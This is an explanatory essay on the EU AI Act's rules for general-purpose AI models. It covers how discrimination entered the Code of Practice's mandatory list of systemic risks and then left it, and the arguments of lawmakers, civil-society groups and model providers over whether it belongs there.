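# Whether discrimination should count as a systemic risk of general-purpose AI models

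## What the AI Act means by models, systems and systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. A separate part concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that power products such as ChatGPT, and requires the companies that make the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code, explains how companies can meet this requirement. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.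 Discrimination was in early drafts but is not among the four. Whether it should be is a question of both law and evidence, and both depend on a few terms, most of them from the Act.

### Three companies and one hiring tool

Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it, and sells access to the model. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool and invites the top twenty applicants to interview.

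Under the definitions in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the language model is a general-purpose AI model because it can competently do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into many products. The company that developed it and put it on the market is its provider, or model provider. The ranking tool is an AI system because it takes an input (CVs) and infers from it an output (a ranking) that can influence the world around it. The software firm is a downstream provider because it provides an AI system that contains a model. The supermarket chain is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

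One company can hold several of these roles. If the model provider sold its own hiring tool, it would have to meet the duties for both models and systems, according to a recital of the EU AI Act. The software firm might train the language model further on a few thousand past hiring decisions. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model in this way as a model provider only in exceptional cases.

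An unfair rejection could start with any of the three. The model may have learned a prejudice from its training text, the software firm may have written instructions that reward the wrong things, or the supermarket may treat a rough ranking as a final decision. The model provider knows how it trained the model but probably doesn't know about the supermarket, while the supermarket knows its applicants but can't inspect the model. Signatories of the Code must give downstream providers documentation about the model, normally within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The standard form for that documentation, which is also used to inform regulators, has an entry for steps taken against bias in the training data.

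### Two tracks of regulation

The Act has one set of rules for systems and another for models. The rules for systems sort them by use into four levels of risk, from illegal practices, such as social scoring, to uses with little or no risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of high risk. The hiring tool would therefore be subject to stricter duties because of its use, whether it ran on the newest language model or on a much simpler program. Amendments have postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

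The rules for models apply however the model is later used. According to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer).

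A smaller group of models carries further duties, and *Article 51* of the EU AI Act provides two ways into it. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The second is designation by the Commission, which can apply to models below that compute figure. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive there, according to another FAQ from the European Commission.

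The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission now describes the threshold as under review. If it does not change while ordinary training runs grow, many models that are far from the most advanced will be classed as having "systemic risk".

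Once a model is in the group, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives its provider four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources;
- to track, document and report serious incidents;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyber-attack.

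The dispute over discrimination is mostly about the second of these.

### The words of the definition

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU market. That impact must arise either from the models' "reach" or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which in the example runs from the model provider to the supermarket.

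Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded" in the leading general-purpose models. The standard is relative, so it rises whenever the best models improve.

The other relevant passage is *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's site. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law in which legislators explain their purposes. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties themselves. Recital 110 lists matters to which "international approaches" had by then drawn attention, including weapons, offensive hacking, self-replicating models and "the ways in which models can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination", whether the harm falls on individuals, communities or whole societies. Earlier, it gives the dissemination of discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk and includes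 "model fairness" among the factors that influence such risks. Lawyers disagree about how much weight a recital can bear against the wording of Article 3(65).

### Discrimination and fundamental rights

The terms "bias" and "discrimination" often appear together, as in the recital, but they mean different things. Researchers who test AI models commonly use "bias" to mean a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. Discrimination is a legal concept, and a measured bias may or may not amount to it. EU equality law consists mainly of directives, which each cover certain traits in certain areas of life but share two basic definitions.

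Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin or sex. If the hiring tool gave one of two otherwise identical CVs a lower score because the surname suggested a Turkish family, and the supermarket rejected that applicant as a result, this would be direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

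Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose the tool deducted points for any gap of more than six months in a work history. The rule would apply to everyone, but it would disadvantage women more, because they more often take long breaks to care for children. The supermarket would then have to justify the rule, for instance by showing that recent experience matters for the job and that no less disadvantageous test would be adequate. Neither form of discrimination requires intent, which is one reason the concepts can apply to decisions made with software.

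The definition of systemic risk in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* refers to "fundamental rights", which include non-discrimination but cover far more. The Act ties the phrase to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 1 of the Act expressly extends it to democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The Charter protects several dozen rights, including privacy, protection of personal data, free expression, fair working conditions and access to a court. Its Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground and lists more than a dozen, including sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

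### The Code of Practice and its legal status

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which ones or how thoroughly. The Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts appointed by its AI Office led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. The final text came out in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

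Signing the Code is voluntary. About 26 companies initially signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta refused because it said the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. Signing is mainly a convenience, because the Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office therefore concentrates on whether signatories keep to it. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a recognised European standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

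The difference has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

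Still, the Code is guidance and cannot change the law. The Commission states that it creates no new obligations, and by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Whether a risk falls under Article 55 therefore depends on whether it meets the definition in Article 3(65), not on whether the Code lists it. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, so the list can change.

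### What a place on the list changes

The list matters most at the first step, when a provider decides which risks to examine. Under the process that Samwald and colleagues laid down, a signatory must treat the four listed risks as systemic risks of its model. It cannot conclude that cyber offence, for example, is not one.

For all other risks, the provider compiles a list of those that might be systemic, studies their nature and sources, and decides which of them are. Non-discrimination is one of the examples it has to draw on when compiling the list, and "discriminatory bias" is among the possible sources of risk. So the provider of the language model in the hiring example would have to consider discrimination, but it could conclude that the risk is not systemic. It would then have to describe the selection process in its report to the AI Office, but it would not have to do any further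 analysis of discrimination under the chapter unless the AI Office challenged its conclusion or new information changed it.

If the provider identifies an unlisted risk as systemic, it must do most of the same work as for a listed one. It must develop scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, and keep monitoring the risk after release.

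A second difference is how the provider decides that a risk is acceptable. For each listed risk, it must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. For cyber offence, one tier might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without expert help. The provider must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. For an unlisted risk, the provider may use another criterion if tiers do not suit the risk. If discrimination had stayed on the list under these rules, every signatory would have had to write capability tiers for it.

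A signatory may then release the model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision in detail, describes how the signatory reached it, and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

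Qualified evaluators who are independent of the provider must also test the model for each identified risk, with adequate time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Like the rules on release, this requirement covers every risk that the provider has identified, listed or not. Had discrimination been listed, outside testing for it would have been required, subject to the same exceptions. It now depends on whether the provider judges discrimination to be a risk when it identifies the model's risks.

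The duty to report serious incidents, however, does not depend on which risks a provider has identified. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which probably include equality law. If the model provider learned that its model had led to such a breach through the supermarket's hiring tool, it would have 15 days under the Code to send an initial report to the AI Office.

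## How discrimination entered and left the Code's mandatory list

The thirteen experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final text. They included large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list in the first two drafts and removed it in the third. They explained the change in a few lines that did not mention discrimination by name.

### A single line in November 2024

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) named six types of risk that providers of the most capable models would have to treat as systemic: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The draft came out on 14 November 2024, in the second month of the work. Its one-line entry on discrimination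 read "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies." The drafters probably took the entry from Recital 110 of the Act, which also contains the last three nouns.

That line set no threshold for "large-scale" and did not explain how a model, rather than the employer or bank using it, would cause the discrimination. The drafters treated the whole list as provisional. In a box of open questions, they asked readers what criteria should determine whether a risk is systemic, so they had chosen the six risks before settling on the criteria.

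The first draft also listed "bias" among "dangerous model propensities", alongside tendencies to deceive and to make things up. Providers would have had to sort these propensities, along with dangerous capabilities, into tiers of severity and name at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards. The provider of the language model in the hiring example would have had to decide in advance what level of bias belonged in that tier.

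### A fuller definition in December 2024

A survey on the first draft drew 354 responses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver et al., 2024) followed on 19 December and cut the list to five by folding automated AI research into a broader entry on loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination and expanded that entry from a line to a paragraph. Some later accounts mistakenly date the removal of discrimination to this draft.

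The entry now covered risks "from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", and the drafters gave two examples. One was the widespread use of models in automated systems that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people. The other was building other products on a model, which could spread an illegal pattern to many of them. For instance, if a language model had learned to associate certain surnames with poor work, every CV-ranking tool that relied on it might make the same association.

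Two notes narrowed the entry. The first excluded the lawful exercise of free expression and of the arts and sciences, so the entry would not have covered a novelist who used a model to write a bigoted character. The second excluded intentional misuse, which limited the entry to discriminatory results that nobody had asked for. It would not have covered a landlord who told a model to reject everyone from one ethnic group, even though that would be illegal. For hacking and weapons, by contrast, the drafters were mainly worried about people who set out to do harm.

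The drafters also answered the question they had put to readers in November. They published the considerations they had used to pick the five risks, in three groups:

- the elements of the definition in Article 3(65), such as a significant impact and a link to high-impact capabilities;
- the nature of the harm, such as whether it arises quickly, spreads from one part of society to another, is hard to reverse, or can start with a few people or events;
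- practical matters, including whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether anyone has shown that aspects of it can be assessed, and whether it is "assessable at the level of model providers".

According to the second draft, a risk met the last of these criteria if assessment methods existed or someone could reasonably develop them, and if a model provider could use them in a meaningful way. The drafters applied this criterion and still listed discrimination, which makes it harder to argue that discrimination later left the list because nobody can measure it on a model. They added that a provider might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them. They didn't say which, though discrimination that depends on how an employer uses a tool is an obvious candidate. They also didn't publish a score for each risk against each criterion, so it is hard to know how clearly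 discrimination met this one.

For every risk it identified, a signatory had to define a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. Where possible, the tiers had to follow a fixed scale that was comparable across companies. Including discrimination on the list would therefore have pushed signatories towards a shared threshold for intolerable bias, which would have been difficult to agree on.

The AI Office added a box to the second draft, where it noted that "systemic risk" is a basic term of the Act and must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the Code. It suggested that the list of risks might therefore belong in official guidelines. The concern was reasonable, since a voluntary document was spelling out what a legally binding term covers, but the list stayed in the Code.

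Discrimination doesn't seem to have been a main point of dispute at this stage. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that industry representatives, roughly a fifth of the participants, resisted duties they considered unworkable or beyond the Act. Civil-society groups wanted stricter duties, but some cared most about catastrophic risks from frontier models and others about near-term risks to privacy and fundamental rights. The analysis covered disputes over outside testing, reporting deadlines and copyright, but did not mention the entry on discrimination.

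### The third draft and the drafters' reasons

Oliver and colleagues dropped discrimination from the mandatory list in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March. They kept the other four risks (hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) but rewrote their entries. Non-discrimination now appeared in a separate appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", as one example of a fundamental right at risk, along with freedom of expression and privacy.

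It was not entirely clear what a provider had to do about the risks in that appendix. The relevant measure imposed a conditional duty. A signatory had to select an unlisted risk for further assessment if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. However, the drafters wrote in a note that the appendix made room for risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which suggests that this was optional. Critics of the draft also read it as optional.

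The drafters gave two reasons in a short summary of changes under the list. They said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also said that some of the risks they had considered were serious but better handled by the Act's own rules on AI systems or by other laws. They named three of those laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs the use of personal data; the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms; and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies.

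Both reasons must have applied to discrimination, since it was the only risk removed from the list in the third draft. The drafters gave no argument for either, and the second is oddly worded because the draft names no equality law, even though the EU's equality directives are the laws that prohibit discrimination in hiring. The omission may mean little, since the drafters introduced their examples with "including". But it is unclear which law they expected to deal with a biased model, and whether any of them would is a separate question.

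The drafters' first reason was probably an objection that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models, because much weaker software can discriminate as well. They were less likely to be objecting that it is a propensity rather than a capability, although they had defined it through "model propensities" in December. Their new entry on harmful manipulation covered a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its ability to do so, and the entry on loss of control covered propensities too, so a risk could evidently rest partly on a propensity and stay on the list.

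They dropped all the practical considerations, including the one about assessment by model providers, because these might change over time or depend on each signatory's circumstances. They did not claim that discrimination had proved impossible to assess.

The same draft changed the rules on risk tiers. Tiers remained compulsory for the listed risks but became optional for other risks they did not suit, and the drafters dropped the requirement for a fixed scale across companies. Providers now had to forecast when their models would acquire dangerous capabilities instead of when a level of harm would occur, because respondents had said capabilities were easier to predict. These changes made the rules for listed risks better suited to weapons and hacking, and would have made them even less suited to discrimination. The drafters didn't say whether this influenced their choice of risks.

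### The lawmakers' protest

Later that month, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. The others came from political groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, which they said the lawmakers had never intended. They mentioned discrimination among the harms providers might now ignore, and wrote that Virkkunen should reject the Code if necessary.

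Civil-society organisations also protested. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that these groups and AI safety advocates accused the drafters of deferring too much to technology companies, while industry groups mostly complained that the text was too restrictive.

### The final text, step by step

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The four risks stayed on the mandatory list, now called "specified" systemic risks, but the drafters had rewritten the procedure for all other risks. The new procedure is in Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, and it depends on Appendices 1.1 to 1.4.

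A signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types to work from, all taken from the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights. The appendix then gives a long list of examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power.

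When compiling this list, the provider must consider general research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones (including incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's panel of independent scientists or other bodies endorsed by the AI Office for this purpose. This gives the AI Office some influence over the process. If it published good evidence that a group of models was producing discriminatory decisions on a large scale, signatories would have to consider that evidence, even though the mandatory list had not changed.

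Next, the provider analyses each risk on its list, starting with the nature of the risk. Appendix 1.2 sets out three "essential characteristics", which repeat the Act's definition, beginning with the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six "contributing characteristics" follow. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it

- increases with a model's capabilities;
- increases with a model's reach;
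- can materialise faster than people can respond;
- can set off other risks;
- is hard to reverse;
- can begin with a small number of people or events.

For the language model in the hiring example, reach is the easiest of the six to establish, because more applicants are exposed to a bias as more employers buy tools that depend on the model. Speed is harder to establish. The main obstacle is the first essential characteristic, because the safety chapter contains no test for when a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. The provider has to interpret the phrase itself, under a general instruction to read the appendices in good faith, considering the Act's definition and the probability and severity of the harm.

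The analysis also covers the sources of each risk, which Appendix 1.3 groups into what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the circumstances in which people use it. "Discriminatory bias" is among the tendencies, as it was in the second and third drafts. The circumstances include the number of users and the use of a model for tasks that do not suit it, both of which matter in hiring. Two references to fundamental rights are new since March, one to capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and one to disregard for those rights as an example of a model being out of line with human values.

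Appendix 1.3 lists possible causes of systemic risk, which the provider must consider when it analyses the risks it has compiled. Including discriminatory bias in this list does not by itself require the provider to measure it in every model or keep it below some level.

After this analysis, the provider decides which of the risks are systemic and adds the four in Appendix 1.4, whatever it has concluded about the others. According to the appendix's introduction, the drafters chose those four by applying the same types, characteristics and sources, together with international approaches. In effect, they followed the procedure themselves and did not include discrimination as a specified risk. The entry on harmful manipulation still touches on the subject, since it extends to "exploitation based on protected characteristics". That would cover a model that helped swindlers target elderly people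 or a religious minority, but not a tool that ranks CVs unfairly.

The final text is somewhat stricter about discrimination than the third draft. Under that draft, from March, a provider had to consider the appendix on other risks "as appropriate". Now every signatory of the chapter must go through the whole procedure and draw on non-discrimination when compiling its list. In the chapter's recitals, signatories are also asked to look ahead at how quickly people are adopting their models when identifying risks, which could be a reason to treat a risk that grows with use as systemic. But the final text is much weaker than the first two drafts, because a provider may still follow the whole procedure and decide that discrimination is not systemic.

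### A mixed verdict in July 2025

The lawmakers who had protested in March were only partly satisfied. Benifei told Andrews that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that companies had no excuse not to follow the Code because they had also won large concessions. But he and four other members of Parliament, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak, Sergey Lagodinsky and Michael McNamara, complained to the Commission, alleging that it had allowed late changes that removed requirements on public transparency and weakened those on assessing and mitigating risk. They were also annoyed that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. Voss wrote that the group still thought the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

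A representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also criticized the Code, telling the press that it remained too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, although the safety chapter had become more streamlined.

The experts who led the work on the safety chapter published a statement about its scope. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they worried that the Act's compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. Among other remedies, they asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, reproduces the statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, its web edition of the text.

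This request would turn the drafters' first reason for shortening the list into a policy for enforcing the Act. A provider that dismissed discrimination as a systemic risk because older and weaker models also cause it would be unlikely to face action from the AI Office.

### Signatures, enforcement and review

The Commission confirmed the Code as an official means of compliance on 1 August 2025. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines if they signed, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign.

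The European Commission's list of signatories now has 21 names besides xAI, fewer than the 26 or so first reported. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among them, and Meta is still absent. The safety chapter may bind fewer companies than the list suggests because, according to the Commission, a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign it. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models that came under the duties in 2025, so the Code's mandatory list certainly matters for those three companies.

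The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and included restricting a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. The drafters had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

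Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a news agency report on the Commission's announcement, named "threats to fundamental rights" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, together with cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. This is weak evidence that the Commission reads the duty more broadly than the Code's list, because the report is a loose summary that leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which are on the list.

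The enforcement known so far mostly concerns risks other than discrimination. The AI Office has sent its first requests for information and opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, as Mätzler notes. A software firm that found a bias in the model behind its hiring tool could presumably use that channel. But in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same month, three organisations, supported by two members of Parliament, urged EU leaders to enforce the Code in full. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they based their case on cyber-attacks and loss of control.

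Official guidance has not filled the gap either. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the part of the Code about who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, but does not address the choice of risks. The AI Office is also drafting a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but model providers will not have to fill it in. Uuk reports that the template is for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, and that their duty to carry out such assessments begins in December 2027.

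The mandatory list could change when the AI Office reviews the Code. The drafters recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first around mid-2027. Restoring discrimination to the list might not bind companies that have already signed. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues assumed that providers would have to sign an updated version before it applied to them.

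## The positions and who holds them

Everyone in this dispute seems to accept that general-purpose models can be biased. They disagree about who should look for the bias, and whether testing a model on its own would find the kind that harms people. The politicians who negotiated the Act and many civil-society groups want discrimination on the mandatory list. Several model providers would leave discrimination for the companies that build and use AI systems to handle. Some researchers and open-source developers doubt that anyone can learn much about either discrimination or weapons by testing a model on its own. The final Code is a compromise that keeps a duty to consider discrimination but leaves it off the mandatory list.

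### Put discrimination on the mandatory list

The Act's negotiators say it covers risks to fundamental rights. In their letter to Henna Virkkunen, they said the law works in two steps. A model is first classified as posing systemic risk because of either its capabilities or its size and reach. Its provider must then assess every systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to fundamental rights. The negotiators accused the drafters of the voluntary code of confusing the two steps by using the test for classifying models to decide which risks count. They added that such a code cannot narrow a definition the legislature has agreed.

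Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of what might go wrong. Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer. By the company's account, R1 took too little computing power to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it because of its number of users. DeepSeek could then have signed the Code as drafted in March 2025 and done nothing about the biases that testers had reported in R1, so the main harm from the model's wide use might have gone unexamined.

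CDT Europe, the Brussels-based arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had objected months earlier, when discrimination was still on the list but came last. In its comments on the first draft, it argued that the drafters had prioritized the wrong risks. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and researchers had already documented bias in general-purpose models. CDT Europe saw little evidence that models added much to the danger of weapons or hacking beyond what other technology already allowed, and it found "loss of control" too vague to evaluate. It expected providers with limited staff to read the order of the list as a ranking, so it asked the drafters either to put the best-evidenced risks first or to state that the order meant nothing. Models have become far more capable since late 2024, which weakens its doubts about weapons and hacking more than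 the rest of its argument.

CDT Europe also wanted a broader entry than "large-scale illegal discrimination". It thought "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, although protecting minorities is the purpose of the right to non-discrimination. A hiring tool that always marked down members of a community of a few thousand people might not count. It was also unclear how equality law applies to models, so a provider's cautious legal department could define "illegal" narrowly, and the provider would then test for very little. The word also left out disadvantages linked to poverty or ill health, which EU equality law does not fully cover. No other risk on the list had to be illegal to count. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, wording it took from EU data protection law.

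After the third draft, the main worry was that providers would ignore anything they did not have to assess. A joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, said that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had identified, and that a provider could refuse to give downstream companies information about a risk it had not selected. The signatories, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe, noted that the drafters had modelled their approach on companies' existing safety frameworks. By the signatories' count, only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Google's and Meta's left out bias altogether, so a Code that followed them would have the same gaps.

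CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) went further and argued that the draft discouraged providers from looking for unlisted risks. Such a risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which CDT said gave providers a ready reason to dismiss it. CDT also valued the risk tiers attached to listed risks, because they forced a company to say in advance what it would not release, and it wanted such limits for fundamental rights too.

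Two arguments support assigning this work to the model provider instead of the employer. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared a general-purpose model to a car engine, for which regulators set standards instead of separately certifying every car that contains it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that most training datasets are closed, so often only the model provider can inspect and clean them. In the hiring example, the software firm could adjust its instructions, but it could not remove a prejudice from text it had never seen. Marcus complained that the third draft covered a narrower range of risks, but she was more positive about it than most of the other critics and called it significant progress.

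Two other organisations took similar views. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) proposed adding broad effects on fundamental rights and the concentration of the market on a few similar models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that the third draft made assessing discrimination optional.

These critics are right only if discrimination by a widely used model meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, even though much weaker software can also discriminate. Model providers must also be able to find and reduce it well enough to justify the effort. Finally, it must be true that providers would neglect the problem if left to their own judgement, and that other laws would not make up for this.

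### Leave discrimination to the rules for AI systems

The clearest industry statement on the subject is *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), a joint paper by several model providers that is in the German parliament's lobby register. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the federal ministry for digital affairs on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft of the code came out, according to the register entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (Lobbyregister, 2025). The register does not list the other providers.

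The companies asked the drafters to remove large-scale discrimination from the list. They argued that it is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and that it depends heavily on how someone builds and deploys a system, which makes it "especially difficult to measure at the model layer". They also noted that the chairs' feedback form on the second draft included an open question that apparently raised the possibility of removal. If so, the chairs were considering the change before they received this paper, though companies had also commented on the first draft.

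The paper does not develop the point about measurement, but the hiring example illustrates it. The same language model may rank CVs for a supermarket, translate leaflets for a hospital and help children with homework. Its provider does not know which jobs the supermarket advertises, who applies, what score earns an interview or whether a manager checks the ranking. Indirect discrimination is especially hard for the provider to judge, because the employer holds the evidence about a rule's effects and justification.

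The provider also can't easily find out after release. The companies wrote that they often have no direct access to business customers' data and that monitoring those customers would threaten privacy. They also rejected treating a large number of users as a sign of risk, because it is not evidence about the model itself. For example, a small provider could have few customers and a dangerous model. The negotiators, by contrast, treat a model's reach as a reason to examine it more closely.

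Microsoft's German subsidiary filed two papers with a similar message, listed in another register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (Lobbyregister, 2025). *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) asked the drafters to limit the duties to what a company can do "exclusively at the model layer". Microsoft argued that a model provider should not have to evaluate every present and future use of its model, because the Act already has requirements for high-risk systems. In its view, it would be enough for the provider to investigate reports from the companies that build and use AI systems, and act where appropriate.

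Microsoft also argued that safety staff are scarce. It was objecting mainly to repeated paperwork and compulsory outside testing, but the argument also applies to the list of risks. A team that spends months defining risk tiers for bias, without knowing how customers will use the model, has less time to test whether the model can help someone hack into a power grid.

The drafters accepted part of this case, saying in March 2025 that other rules would deal better with some serious risks. According to the joint civil-society letter, supporters of the draft also argued that risks to fundamental rights arise more clearly in systems than in models, and that the Code should make compliance as easy as possible by building on existing company frameworks. The drafting principles in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provide a further reason. They state that no duty should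 be an excessive burden for what it achieves, but that duties should be stricter where a harm is uncertain and could be severe. This is nearly the opposite of CDT Europe's view that well-evidenced harms should come first. Someone who accepts the drafters' principle can agree that bias is much better documented than loss of control and still want companies to spend more on loss of control, because a single failure could be irreversible.

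However, the drafters did not adopt the companies' argument as a general rule. In April 2025, after discrimination had left the list, Microsoft asked them to remove harmful manipulation as well, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It repeated almost word for word the joint paper's reasons against listing discrimination, saying that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on deployment and was hard to measure on a model. Microsoft added that the Act already prohibits manipulative systems. The drafters kept manipulation on the list, so they must have thought either that the argument was weaker in that case or that something else outweighed it, but they haven't explained which.

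The case for leaving discrimination to the rules for systems holds only if discrimination comes mainly from choices made after the model leaves its provider, so that testing the model would reveal little about it. Tests for weapons and hacking risks, by contrast, would have to be informative without knowledge of the user. Downstream companies would also need enough information and power to correct a bias they did not create, and the rules that apply to them would have to work in practice, including for systems that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

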